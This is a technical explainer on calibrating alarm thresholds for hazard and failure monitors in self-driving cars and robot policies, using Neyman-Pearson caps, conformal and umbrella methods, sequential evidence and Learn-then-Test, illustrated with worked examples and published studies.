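Engineers can shorten this by collecting hazards separately, such as on a test track, and correcting for the base rate afterwards. Elkan proves a formula for how the probability of a case changes when only the base rate changes. In a dataset with equal numbers of hazards and normal segments, a score with a likelihood ratio of 10 corresponds to a 91% probability of a hazard. On the road, with one hazard in 10,000 segments, the same score corresponds to 0.1%. Engineers can therefore check their estimates in the balanced dataset, near 91%, where they have many examples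 of both kinds. The correction holds only if hazards on the test track produce the same distribution of scores as hazards on the road, and likewise for normal segments. If staged hazards are easier to detect than real ones, engineers would underestimate the probability of a hazard at every score near the threshold, and the alarm would come too late.

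## How can the false-alarm rate be capped using recordings of normal operation?

To cap the false-alarm rate, a team decides how often the monitor may raise an alarm in normal driving, for example in one of every 1,000 normal segments, and then lowers the threshold as far as that limit allows. The team can find this threshold using only recordings of normal driving, whereas the cost rule needs an agreed cost ratio and enough recorded hazards to find the score at which it applies. Recordings of normal driving are easy to get. In the running example, a car collects almost 1,000 normal segments in 17 hours but records only about one hazard a week.

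### The fewest misses under a cap

Let α be the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The Neyman-Pearson problem is to find the alarm rule that misses the fewest hazards while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below α. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved it for hypothesis tests in 1933. By their lemma, the best rule raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a constant c, chosen to make the false-alarm rate exactly α.

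This is because α works like a budget. Raising an alarm at a given score uses up budget in proportion to how often normal segments produce that score, and catches the hazards that produce the same score. The likelihood ratio is the share of hazards caught per unit of budget, so the best plan is to raise alarms at the scores with the highest ratios first and stop when the budget runs out.

The proof takes a few lines. Let h(s) and g(s) be the frequencies with which hazards and normal segments produce the score s. Let A*(s) be 1 if the likelihood-ratio rule raises an alarm at s and 0 if it doesn't, and let A(s) be the same for any other rule within the cap. The product (A* − A) × (h − c × g) is never negative, because A* is 1 wherever h is larger than c × g and 0 everywhere else. Adding it up over all scores gives

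d* − d ≥ c × (α − f) ≥ 0,

where d* is the detection rate of the likelihood-ratio rule, and d and f are the detection and false-alarm rates of the other rule. No rule within the cap can therefore catch more hazards. Neither the base rate nor the costs appear anywhere in the argument.

The lemma is about likelihood ratios, and a threshold on the score is equivalent only if higher scores always have higher ratios. This holds in the running example but not for the invented monitor whose hazard scores bunch around 2.37, because its likelihood ratio peaks at a score of 3.16 and then falls. Under a false-alarm cap of 0.01%, a threshold on that monitor's score catches 0.35% of hazards, while raising alarms only in a narrow band around 3.16 would catch 0.85%. Finding that band requires recordings of hazards, so a team with only normal recordings has to assume that a higher score means a hazard is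 more likely.

In the running example, a cap of 0.1% gives a threshold of 3.09. The car then makes about ten needless stops a week and misses 54% of hazards. At the threshold of 2.27, which was best when a miss was counted as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it missed only 23% but made more than ten times as many needless stops. With the cap in place, only a better monitor could reduce the misses.

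Statisticians who use this method normally cap the more serious error, such as telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. For a car, missing a hazard is the more serious error, but capping the miss rate requires recordings of hazards, which are far scarcer than recordings of normal operation. Capping the false-alarm rate is easier, but it does not limit the miss rate.

### Matching the rate on a sample

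The obvious way to cap the false-alarm rate is to score some recorded normal segments and set the threshold so that at most a share α of them exceed it, but the true rate can often still be above α. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 points each. About half the points came from a bell curve centred on 0, which corresponds to normal segments, and the rest from a bell curve centred on 2. In each dataset they chose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the normal points exceeded. Because they knew the curves, they could calculate each threshold's true false-alarm rate, and only about half of the thresholds kept it below 5%.

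Cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and averages the false-alarm rate over them, did no better. In another simulation, about 30% of thresholds read off ROC curves from separate test data still exceeded the cap.

The method fails because the recorded scores are a random sample. The score that 5% of the sample exceeds is as likely to be too low as too high, and when it is too low, the true false-alarm rate exceeds the cap. The problem is worse when the cap is very low. With a cap of 0.1% and 1,000 normal segments, the method sets the threshold at the second-highest score, which one segment exceeds. The true false-alarm rate at that threshold is 0.2% on average and has a 74% chance of exceeding the cap.

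### The umbrella algorithm

Tong, Feng and Li's remedy is to raise the threshold by just enough to make a broken cap unlikely. They call the method an umbrella algorithm because it covers any classifier that produces a score. For a monitor it works as follows:

1. Set aside n normal segments that played no part in training the monitor, and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
2. Choose α, and choose δ, the acceptable probability that the true false-alarm rate turns out to be above α.
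3. For each rank k from 1 to n, compute v(k) = the sum from j = k to n of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j items out of n.
4. Find the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ. The k-th lowest score is the threshold.

v(k) is the probability that the k-th lowest recorded score is too low a threshold to meet the cap. Let q be the score that exactly a share α of all normal segments exceed. We don't know q, but any threshold below it gives a false-alarm rate above α. The k-th lowest score is below q exactly when at least k of the n recorded scores are. Each recorded score is below q with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the number below q follows a binomial distribution, and v(k) is the probability that this number is k or more. The calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how the monitor works. If several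 segments can have exactly the same score, v(k) is an upper bound.

With 10,000 normal segments, a cap of 0.1% and a δ of 5%, ten of the recorded scores are above q on average. There is a 3% chance that four or fewer are above q, and a 7% chance that five or fewer are. The algorithm therefore picks the fifth-highest score, rank 9,996. This margin of safety makes the monitor miss more hazards, 62% on average compared with 54% if the team knew q.

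The original version uses half of the normal data to train the classifier and half to set the threshold. Tong, Feng and Li also tried repeating the split several times and combining the resulting classifiers by vote. In their simulations, this kept the false-alarm rate capped and lowered and steadied the miss rate, but their proof covers only a single split.

The algorithm needs a minimum number of recorded segments, n. The highest threshold it can choose is the highest recorded score, which is too low with probability (1 − α)^n. For that probability to be at most δ, n must be at least log δ / log(1 − α). With α and δ both at 5%, the minimum is 59 segments. Lowering α to 0.1% raises it to 2,995 segments, or about 50 hours of driving.

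### The conformal threshold

Split conformal prediction, a family of methods for putting error bounds on any model's output, needs fewer recordings. It sets the threshold at the score of rank k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number.

The proof ranks the score of a new normal segment among the n recorded scores. If the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. It exceeds the k-th lowest recorded score only if it takes one of the top n + 1 − k ranks, which has probability (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1). Since k is at least (1 − α)(n + 1), this probability is at most α. Rounding k up lowers it by less than 1 / (n + 1), so the cap isn't much stricter than intended. The threshold exists only if k is no larger than n, which requires n + 1 to be at least 1/α. A cap of 5% therefore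 needs at least 19 recorded segments, and a cap of 0.1% needs at least 999.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, state the same rule using a p-value for each new segment. The p-value is (k + 1) / (n + 1), where n is the number of recorded scores and k is the number of those at least as suspicious as the new one. The monitor raises an alarm when the p-value is α or less. The smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1), so with fewer than 999 recordings the monitor could never raise an alarm at α = 0.1%.

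### What the extra recordings buy

The umbrella algorithm needs three times as many recordings as the conformal threshold for the same cap because it gives a stronger guarantee. The conformal threshold gives an average guarantee, which holds across many teams that each record their own calibration set, because the probability in the rank argument covers both the new segment and the choice of recordings. Bates and colleagues describe a company that buys one expensive dataset and builds one detection system from it. The company can learn little about how its own system will perform from an average over other companies' datasets. The umbrella algorithm gives a high-probability guarantee, which holds for all but a share δ of possible calibration sets.

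With 999 normal segments, the conformal threshold for a 0.1% cap is the highest recorded score. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 0.1% if none of the 999 scores reached q, which has probability 0.999^999, or about 37%. The table compares the two methods in the running example, with δ set to 5% for the umbrella algorithm. The miss rates are averages over possible calibration sets.

| Normal segments | Driving time | Conformal: chance of breaking the 0.1% cap | Conformal: miss rate | Umbrella: chance of breaking the 0.1% cap | Umbrella: miss rate |
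|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 17 hours | 37% | 59% | no threshold | no threshold |
| 2,995 | 50 hours | 20% | 61% | 5% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 1 week | 46% | 54% | 3% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 10 weeks | 49% | 54% | 5% | 56% |

With more recordings, the true false-alarm rate at the conformal threshold tends to exceed the cap by less, but it doesn't become less likely to exceed it. That chance approaches one half, with some jumps because ranks are whole numbers. With 100,000 segments, the true rate is typically within 10% of the target, so exceeding the cap hardly matters. With 999 segments, one calibration set in twenty gives a true rate of 0.3% or more, which means at least 30 false alarms a week where the team planned for ten. About one in ten gives a rate below 0.01%, at which the monitor misses more than three quarters of hazards.

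A carmaker that calibrates once and installs the threshold in every car can't rely on these errors to average out. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the problem with two calibration sets. If the scores in one set happen to be low, the p-values of all later segments tend to be too small, and every car with that threshold raises too many alarms. The average guarantee suits a team that recalibrates often, but if a single threshold will be used for years, the stronger guarantee is well worth 50 hours of driving. With ten weeks of recordings, the choice makes little difference, since one method sets the threshold at the 100th-highest score and the other at the 84th.

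Modern neural networks appear to need this calibration as much as the simpler classifiers of 2016 did. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, sorted molecules by properties such as whether they cause mutations. They report that neural networks without this calibration could exceed the target error rate in 70–90% of repeated experiments, even when their overall accuracy was high. Setting the threshold with the umbrella algorithm kept the error rate at the chosen level on four collections of molecules. These collections are small, which makes uncalibrated scores especially unstable.

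Both guarantees hold only if the team chooses α before looking at the scores. If it tries several caps and keeps the most convenient threshold, the stated probabilities no longer apply. Bates and colleagues derive an upper limit on the false-alarm rate that holds for all thresholds at once, so it remains valid when a team chooses its threshold after seeing the results. However, at any single threshold, this limit is looser than one derived for that threshold alone.

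A team with too few recordings may assume a shape for the score distribution. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) does this for medical data. One of its examples has only 31 patients with the rarer of two lung cancers, too few for the umbrella algorithm at 5%. The paper assumes bell curves and calculates the threshold from estimated averages and spreads, which removes the minimum sample size. For a cap of 0.1%, the result depends almost entirely on the assumed tail. If a team assumes a bell curve, it would set the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average. If scores from normal operation instead follow Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, scaled to the same average and spread, the true false-alarm rate would be about 0.5%, five times the cap.

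### A budget for an object detector

Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024) applied a cap to road scenes in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*. Their detector attaches an uncertainty to every object it reports, and a threshold removes the most uncertain reports. A false alarm means removing a correct report, and a miss means keeping a wrong one. They argue that the harm from each error is hard to define and varies between applications, so they set a limit on one error and minimise the other.

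When allowed to discard at most 5% of correct reports, the best combination of uncertainties removed about 72% of wrong reports on KITTI, a dataset of fairly clear street scenes. It removed 38% on BDD100K, which has more varied weather and times of day, and 46% on CODA, a collection of unusual road situations. Before the uncertainties were corrected for systematic errors and object size, they removed at most 15% of wrong reports on KITTI and 2% on BDD100K under the same limit. Tightening the limit from 5% to 2% roughly halved the share of wrong reports removed on all three datasets.

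When errors are rare, a 5% budget can remove more correct reports than wrong ones. On KITTI, the detector made about two wrong reports for every 100 correct ones. Out of 10,000 correct and 200 wrong reports, the threshold would remove about 500 correct ones and 145 wrong ones. Each correct report removed may be a real car or pedestrian that the vehicle then no longer detects. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues mention that safety rules might require a 1% budget instead.

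They also read the threshold off the ROC curve of a validation set, the method that failed in half of Tong, Feng and Li's simulations. The 5% false-alarm rate was measured on that set and is not guaranteed on new images, though the excess may be small if the set is large. They could get a guarantee by choosing a different rank, without changing the detector.

### Hazards among the normal recordings

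Both methods assume that every segment in the calibration set is normal. If some contain unnoticed hazards, their high scores raise the threshold. The false-alarm rate still stays under the cap, but the monitor misses more hazards.

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 15% of the supposedly normal cases belong to the other class. The two classes follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, and the false-alarm rate is capped at 5%. The correct threshold is 1.645, but setting it from the contaminated data gives 2.52. The higher threshold lowers the true false-alarm rate to 0.6% and raises the miss rate from 36% to 70%.

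The effect of contamination depends on its size relative to the cap. In the running example, a team could skip labeling and treat every recorded minute as normal. Only one minute in 10,000 would be a hazard, so with plenty of recordings the threshold for a 0.1% cap would rise from 3.09 to about 3.10, which hardly changes the miss rate. But if the recordings came from deliberately difficult test drives and 1% of them were unnoticed hazards, the threshold would rise to about 4.29 and the monitor would miss 90% of hazards.

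Yao and colleagues correct for this by estimating how far the apparent false-alarm rate at a threshold t is above the true one. The difference is

(1 − m₀) / (m₀ − m₁) × (N(t) − H(t)).

Here m₀ is the share of segments labelled normal that really are normal, and m₁ is the share of segments labelled as hazards that are really normal. N(t) and H(t) are the shares of the two labelled groups with scores up to t. For each rank, the algorithm calculates an upper limit on the apparent rate, subtracts the estimated difference, and takes the lowest rank at which the result is within the cap. The method's weakness is that someone has to supply m₀ and m₁. Overstating the contamination lowers the threshold too far, so the false-alarm rate exceeds the cap. Yao and colleagues found that this happened too often even with estimates that were right on average. They recommend deliberately understating the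 contamination, which loses part of the improvement. The correction also needs a set of segments labelled as hazards, which a team with only normal recordings doesn't have.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found the same loss of detections with conformal thresholds on nine datasets. They warn against simply deleting the highest scores from the calibration set. Suppose a team has 10,000 segments, all of them normal, and deletes the top ten as suspicious. The conformal threshold for a 0.1% cap then falls from the 10th-highest of the original scores to the 19th-highest, and the average false-alarm rate nearly doubles, to 0.19%. They propose having people check a limited number of the highest-scoring cases, such as 50, and removing only confirmed outliers. For a car, this would mean watching less than an hour of video.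 In their experiments, this method recovered many of the lost detections without inflating the false-alarm rate.

Two kinds of labelling error can lower the threshold enough to push the false-alarm rate above the cap. Reviewers may miss hazards and leave them in the calibration set, which lowers the threshold if the monitor is so poor that it scores those hazards below normal segments. The more likely error in practice is that reviewers label strange but harmless scenes as hazards and remove them from the set. Such scenes tend to have the highest normal scores, so removing them also lowers the threshold.

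### Minutes from the same drive

The umbrella algorithm assumes that the recorded scores are independent, which Tong, Feng and Li name as a limitation. Scores from driving data are far from independent. If low sun shines into the camera, the scores may stay high for half an hour, and a calibration set with many such minutes from one drive contains much less information than the same number of independent scores.

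In the worst case, all the minutes of a drive have nearly the same score. Fifty hours of recordings from 50 one-hour drives would then amount to only 50 independent samples. With a δ of 5%, the lowest cap that 50 samples can support is 5.8%, which is 58 times the team's target of 0.1%. Real recordings will be somewhere between this case and full independence, but you can't tell where from the sorted list of scores.

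The simplest remedy is to draw one random minute from each drive, which makes the minutes independent if the drives are independent. A cap of 0.1% then requires 2,995 drives with the umbrella algorithm, or 999 with the conformal threshold, which only requires the drives to be exchangeable. Most of the recorded minutes go unused, but a fleet of 100 cars making five drives a day each would record 2,995 drives in six days. A team could also give each drive a single score, such as its highest, to cap the share of drives, rather than minutes, with a false alarm.

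Calibration drives also have to resemble later ones. If the team records only in summer and the cars then drive through winter, a new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank, and neither guarantee applies.

### The cost ratio behind a cap

Like any other threshold, a cap on the false-alarm rate implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because the Neyman-Pearson rule, as Feng and colleagues point out, also compares the probability of a hazard with a fixed limit. In the running example, a cap of 0.1% makes the car brake when the probability of a hazard is above about 1.2%, which is the right limit if a miss is as bad as 85 false alarms. A cap of 1% implies that a miss is as bad as about 840 false alarms, and a cap of 0.01% implies about 13.

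The implied ratio also depends on the base rate. If hazards became ten times rarer, the ratio implied by a 0.1% cap would rise from 85 to 850, because the cap leaves the threshold unchanged while the cost rule would raise it.

Calculating the ratio a cap implies between misses and false alarms matters most when a team picks the cap out of habit. Tong, Feng and Li's algorithm sets α to 5% by default, a conventional value in hypothesis testing. In the running example, that implies that one miss is as bad as 6,500 false alarms. A team may hold that view, but it should base it on the effects of needless stops and missed hazards, which the convention doesn't account for. The calculation requires estimates of the base rate and of how often hazards produce scores near the threshold. Even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three can show that a cap is absurd.

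A cap is easier to defend when it reflects a real limit. Suppose 100 cars drive around the clock, and each alarm calls a remote operator who spends ten minutes on it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the fleet makes about 1,000 needless calls a week, which take 168 hours to handle, enough to occupy one operator's desk around the clock. If the company has only one desk, a higher rate would leave calls unanswered, including some about real hazards, so 0.1% is a sensible cap whatever the cost ratio. Whether to pay for a second desk again depends on costs. The second desk would allow a rate of 0.2%, at which the monitor in the running example misses 45% of hazards instead of 54%.

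## How is a false-alarm cap kept over a whole run?

A monitor checks its score many times during a run, and each check can raise a false alarm. Suppose each check has a 1% false-alarm rate and a run contains 100 independent checks. The probability that a normal run has no alarms is then 0.99^100, or 37%, so 63% of normal runs contain at least one false alarm.

Real checks are correlated, so this figure can't be computed from the error rate of single checks alone. If all 100 scores in a run were identical, the false alarms would all fall in the same 1% of normal runs. When scores tend to rise and fall together, as they do under a low sun, the true figure is between 1% and the figure for independent checks.

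Suppose each drive in the running example lasts one hour, split into 60 one-minute segments, and at most 1% of normal drives may contain a false alarm. One option is to divide the cap equally among the minutes, which allows each a false-alarm rate of 1 in 6,000. This meets the cap however the minutes are correlated, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the chances for each minute. But it requires a threshold of 3.59, where the monitor misses 72% of hazards. If the normal scores within each drive were identical, a threshold of 2.33 would meet the same cap and the monitor would miss only 25%. Dividing the cap also takes much more data, because the conformal rule would need 5,999 exchangeable minutes, each from a different drive, while a threshold set on whole drives needs only 99 drives.

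Most research on such thresholds comes from robotics, where a run is one attempt at a task such as stacking blocks. The monitors mostly watch the robot's policy, the neural network that turns camera images and other inputs into movements, rather than perception alone. The methods for setting the threshold carry over to perception monitors because they use only the scores from each run and a label for whether the run was normal. However, the error rates measured in these studies don't apply to perception monitors. Task failures are also not always hazards, since a robot can drop a cable without endangering anyone.

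### The highest score in each run

The simplest method reduces each run to one number:

1. Collect n normal runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Score each run from start to finish with the alarm switched off, and keep only its highest score.
3. Sort these n maxima from lowest to highest and set the threshold at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the cap on the share of normal runs with an alarm.

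A new normal run raises an alarm only if its highest score passes the threshold. The probability of this is at most α, however the scores within a run are correlated, because the rank argument from the previous section also applies to whole runs. A team that wants a high-probability guarantee can apply the umbrella algorithm to the runs' highest scores. With δ at 5%, a 1% cap then requires at least 299 normal drives instead of 99. A fleet of 100 cars can record that many in a day, but all the drives would share that day's weather.

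The method assumes that calibration runs and later runs are exchangeable, including in length, because a longer run has more chances of a high score. If the minutes are independent, a threshold of 3.59 causes false alarms in 1% of one-hour drives but in 3% of three-hour drives. A car that drives around the clock has no natural runs, so its designers have to choose a length. A drive with a dozen false alarms also counts the same towards the cap as a drive with one. That suits a robot that stops at the first alarm, but a car that brakes and carries on could stay within its cap and still brake needlessly many times on a few drives.

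Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, set a threshold this way for a two-armed robot that a technician steers remotely to plug in cables in a data centre. Their monitor is closer to perception than most. It uses a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras and joint sensors will show next. The model is trained only on normal runs, and the score is its uncertainty about the prediction. Ward and colleagues smooth the score over 50 readings, so that brief fluctuations have little effect, and then take each run's maximum smoothed score.

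The experiment used seven normal runs to set the threshold, seven more to test it, and nine failed runs, in most of which the robot dropped the cable. The target was a false-alarm rate of at most 15%. Averaged over 32 random divisions of the normal runs, the monitor flagged 12% of normal runs and 95% of failures. The result for normal runs varied by about 17 percentage points either way, so the average is a poor guide to the false-alarm rate from any single calibration.

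When Ward and colleagues gave each moment a random score in the same test, the procedure flagged 45% of normal runs. With a threshold set on run maxima, a bad score should only reduce detections, not push false alarms past the cap. They attribute the gaps between target and result to the small number of normal runs.

As they describe it, they also set the threshold at the plain 85% quantile of the calibration maxima, without the conformal correction that replaces n with n + 1. Without this correction, the cap on false alarms is only approximate. The error is negligible for large calibration sets, but not for seven runs. The uncorrected rule sets the threshold at the second-highest maximum, which a new normal run exceeds with probability 2/8, or 25%. The corrected rule uses the highest maximum, which lowers that probability to 12.5%.

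### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold has to be above the highest scores that normal runs produce, even if these all come from one difficult stretch. For example, a shuttle bus on a fixed one-hour route might spend five minutes in a dark tunnel, where its normal scores average 2 instead of 0. If the minutes are otherwise independent, the threshold has to be 4.88 to keep false alarms to 1% of trips. If a hazard raises the score by 3, the monitor then catches it 55% of the time in the tunnel but only 3% of the time elsewhere.

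A functional conformal band replaces the constant with a threshold that follows the usual course of the score:

1. Divide the normal calibration runs into two groups.
2. At each time t, average the scores of the first group. This gives the mean profile μ(t).
3. Choose a width profile w(t), such as a constant or the spread of the first group's scores at time t.
4. For each run in the second group, find R, the largest value that (score − μ(t)) / w(t) reaches during the run.
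5. Sort the values of R and take the one at the conformal rank, (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up, where m is the number of runs in the second group. Call it q. The threshold at time t is μ(t) + q × w(t).

A normal run crosses this threshold only if its own R exceeds q. The band is therefore the run-maximum method applied to rescaled scores, and the same proof covers it. For the bus, the threshold becomes 5.59 in the tunnel and 3.59 elsewhere, and the monitor catches the hazard 28% of the time in both places. Compared with the constant threshold, detection is much better on the open road but worse in the tunnel, so the constant threshold would be better if most hazards occurred in the tunnel.

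The cap holds even when the runs are badly aligned in time, but the band becomes too wide to be of much use. If traffic makes the bus reach the tunnel at a different minute on each trip, for example, the mean profile blurs and the band has to widen. Aligning the runs by position along the route would work better, and an aircraft's approaches could be aligned by distance from the runway. Ordinary car trips may have no typical profile at all. The method also uses some of the normal runs to build the profile, and the second group alone must contain 99 runs for a cap of 1%.

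*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of threshold on three simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks, and two real ones, such as folding a rope. Its monitor uses two scores. One rises when the camera images look unlike those from successful runs, and the other rises when the policy proposes widely scattered movements for the same situation. The monitor raises an alarm only when both scores pass their thresholds at the same moment. Such alarms can't be more frequent than those from either score alone, so a false-alarm cap that holds for either score also holds for the combination.

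Römer and colleagues calibrated on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, and averaged their results over caps from 1% to 10%. The band flagged 16% of successful test runs, and a constant threshold on run maxima flagged 13%. They also tested a threshold set separately at each moment, which doesn't correct for repeated checks and has no guarantee for the whole run. It flagged 35% of successful runs but caught 91% of failures, compared with 72% for the band and 59% for the constant threshold. Its alarms also came earlier, after 30% of the maximum run length on average, compared with 47% for the band and 45% for the constant threshold. Römer and colleagues chose the threshold type by a measure that rewards early alarms, so their headline results come from the threshold without a guarantee.

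Even the band and the constant exceeded their caps, which averaged 5.5%. Most test runs contained deliberate changes, such as blocks of a different size, which the guarantee does not cover. Ten calibration runs are also too few for caps this low, because no threshold taken from their maxima can keep a single score's average false-alarm rate below 1 in 11 (9%).

Their band also uses an uncorrected quantile, but it measures deviations in both directions, which tends to make the upper threshold stricter. Römer and colleagues also trained and calibrated the image score on the same successful runs. They acknowledge that their proof requires separate runs, but report that using the same ones worked well.

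A stricter cap raises the band, so a climbing score takes longer to reach it. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) traced this trade-off in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* by varying the cap from 1% to 100%. They monitored vision-language-action (VLA) models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their method trains the monitor to find the moments that distinguish failed runs from successful ones, using labels that record only whether each run failed, not when.

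On simulated tasks with a policy called OpenVLA, their monitor reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on new ones, averaged over caps of 15%, 20% and 25%. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, a balanced accuracy of 0.85 would mean the monitor caught about 90% of failures. When late alarms lose credit in proportion to the time elapsed, the 0.85 falls to 0.66, which implies that alarms on failed runs came roughly two fifths of the way through on average. Caps this loose may be tolerable for a robot arm that can pause and try again, but on a car they would allow a false alarm every four to seven trips.

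### Evidence that builds up

Run maxima and bands respond to single high scores, or to averages over a short window. A fault such as a fogged lens may instead raise every score slightly. Another method accumulates evidence over the run. The evidence starts at 1, and after each check the monitor multiplies it by a factor that is above 1 when the score looks suspicious and below 1 when it looks normal. The factors can't be negative, and in normal operation each factor's expected value, given all earlier observations in the run, must be at most 1. The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 100 for a cap of 1%.

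By Ville's inequality, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/α in a normal run is at most α. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with one coin and plays games that are fair or worse. If the gambler stops on reaching 100 coins and gets there with probability p, the expected final holding is at least 100 × p. The games can't raise the expectation above the one starting coin, so p is at most 1%. The bound covers all moments of the run together, so nobody has to fix the run's length in advance.

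In the running example, the likelihood ratio is a natural factor because its average over normal scores is exactly 1. Suppose fog on the lens raises the average score from 0 to 1 for a whole one-hour drive. The likelihood ratio for this shift is e^(s − 0.5), where s is the score. Multiplying these ratios brings the evidence to 100 in about 11 minutes on average. A constant threshold of 3.59 would detect the shift in only about a quarter of such drives.

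This speed depends on the fault being present from the start. In normal driving, the evidence typically shrinks by a factor of about 1.6 a minute, to around one three-millionth after half an hour. A fault that begins then needs another half hour just to bring the evidence back to 1. With factors closer to 1, the evidence shrinks less in normal driving but also grows more slowly once a fault begins.

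*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a safety proof that may be faulty. A barrier certificate is a non-negative function of the system's state that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. With such a function, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the function's starting value. A function learned from data may violate the condition on its expected value, so Cao and colleagues test that condition during operation. Their factor at each step is 1 + λ × (the increase in the function since the last step). The bet size λ depends only on earlier steps of the same run. If the certificate is valid, the expected increase is zero or less, so the expected factor is at most 1.

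Cao and colleagues also let the alarm level vary over a run of known length. Requiring more evidence early preserves the cap, while requiring less gives earlier alarms but raises the limit on false alarms. They note that an alarm means the data no longer support the certificate, not that an accident is imminent. In a closed-loop test on a VLA policy, linking the alarm to a predefined intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs.

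This approach needs no calibration runs because the definition of a valid certificate also defines normal behaviour. A perception monitor has no such definition, so its designers would need to know how normal scores are distributed given the earlier scores in the same drive. This is hard to establish when scores are correlated. If a low sun raised every score in a harmless drive by 1, the evidence in the example would reach 100 just as quickly as with a fogged lens.

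Designers can avoid this assumption by treating the accumulated evidence as another score and setting its threshold from the maximum it reaches in each normal run. The cap then depends only on the runs being exchangeable, but the delay remains. Römer and colleagues found that a monitor that summed its scores over the whole run raised alarms much later than one that summed them over a sliding window. They concluded that the whole-run monitor recognised failures mainly because failed runs last longer and so build up higher totals. A monitor that used only the latest score, with a separate threshold for each moment, raised alarms slightly earlier but flagged most successful runs.

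### Capping false alarms and misses together

None of these methods limits how many failures the monitor misses. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, limit both error rates with a procedure called Learn-then-Test, which requires recorded failures as well as successes. Their monitor is a small network that reads the internal activity of a VLA model. They count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the moment when the mistake becomes apparent. The procedure works as follows:

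1. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate α, the lowest acceptable share β of failures caught in time, and the acceptable probability δ that the chosen threshold breaks either limit.
2. For each candidate threshold, calculate how likely it would be to see so few false alarms among the calibration successes if the true rate were α. Do the same for late or missed alarms among the calibration failures, assuming a true rate of 1 − β. Both probabilities come from the binomial distribution.
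3. Keep the larger of the two probabilities. The threshold passes if this number is small enough.
4. Among the thresholds that pass, use the one that caught the most calibration failures in time. If none passes, return no threshold.

When many thresholds are tested, a bad one might pass by luck, so each test has to be stricter than δ, the allowed chance of accepting any threshold that breaks a limit. Podolinsky and colleagues set δ to 10% and use a list of 181 thresholds with 40 fixed starting points. From each starting point, they work up the list until a threshold fails, testing each one at a level of 0.25%, which is 10% divided by 40. This keeps the overall chance of accepting a bad threshold to at most 10%.

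Podolinsky and colleagues split their recorded runs of 218 simulated manipulation tasks in 14 ways. Each split kept some tasks out of training as new ones and treated the rest as familiar. Several splits shared the same new tasks, so there were only ten different sets. Each calibration set had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. With a false-alarm cap of 20% and a requirement to catch at least 35% of failures in time, the procedure returned a threshold in 7 of the 14 splits. In these splits, the monitor flagged an average of 10% of new successes on familiar tasks and caught 58% of failures in time, and both limits held in all seven. With a cap of 10%, the procedure found thresholds for fewer than half of the splits at every detection target they tried.

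For the same monitor and a 20% cap, the run-maximum method returned a threshold in every split. It averaged 19% false alarms and caught 73% of failures in time, but the cap held in only 57% of the splits. This is consistent with the method's guarantee, which covers only the average, although Podolinsky and colleagues argue that such methods can give a false sense of safety. The comparison with Learn-then-Test is also uneven, because its cap held every time it returned a threshold, but it returned one in only half of the splits. Neither guarantee extends to new tasks, where false alarms rose to 37% for the run-maximum method and 16% for Learn-then-Test.

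### Small calibration sets and frequent failures

The table shows results for the studies that report both error rates. The figures for Podolinsky and colleagues are for familiar tasks.

| Study | Threshold | Normal calibration runs | Cap | False alarms | Failures caught | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | run maxima | 7 | 15% | 12% | 95% | not given |
| Römer and colleagues | run maxima | 10 or 50 | 1–10% | 13% | 59% | 45% of maximum length |
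| Römer and colleagues | band | 10 or 50 | 1–10% | 16% | 72% | 47% of maximum length |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | run maxima | 66–90 | 20% | 19% | 73% | before the mistake is apparent |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | band | 66–90 | 20% | 18% | 54% | before the mistake is apparent |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | Learn-then-Test | 66–90 | 20% | 10% | 58% | before the mistake is apparent |

The band did better than run maxima in one study and worse in the other, so neither method is consistently better. The studies use different tasks, scores and definitions of a caught failure, so their detection rates aren't comparable.

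No calibration set in the table could support a cap of 1%. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 normal calibration runs on their real robot, so the run-maximum method couldn't support a cap below about 7%. Learn-then-Test needs more runs. At their test level of 0.25%, even 90 successful runs without a false alarm can't establish a rate below 6.4%, and a 1% cap would take 597. A robotics laboratory may struggle to collect that many, but a car fleet would not.

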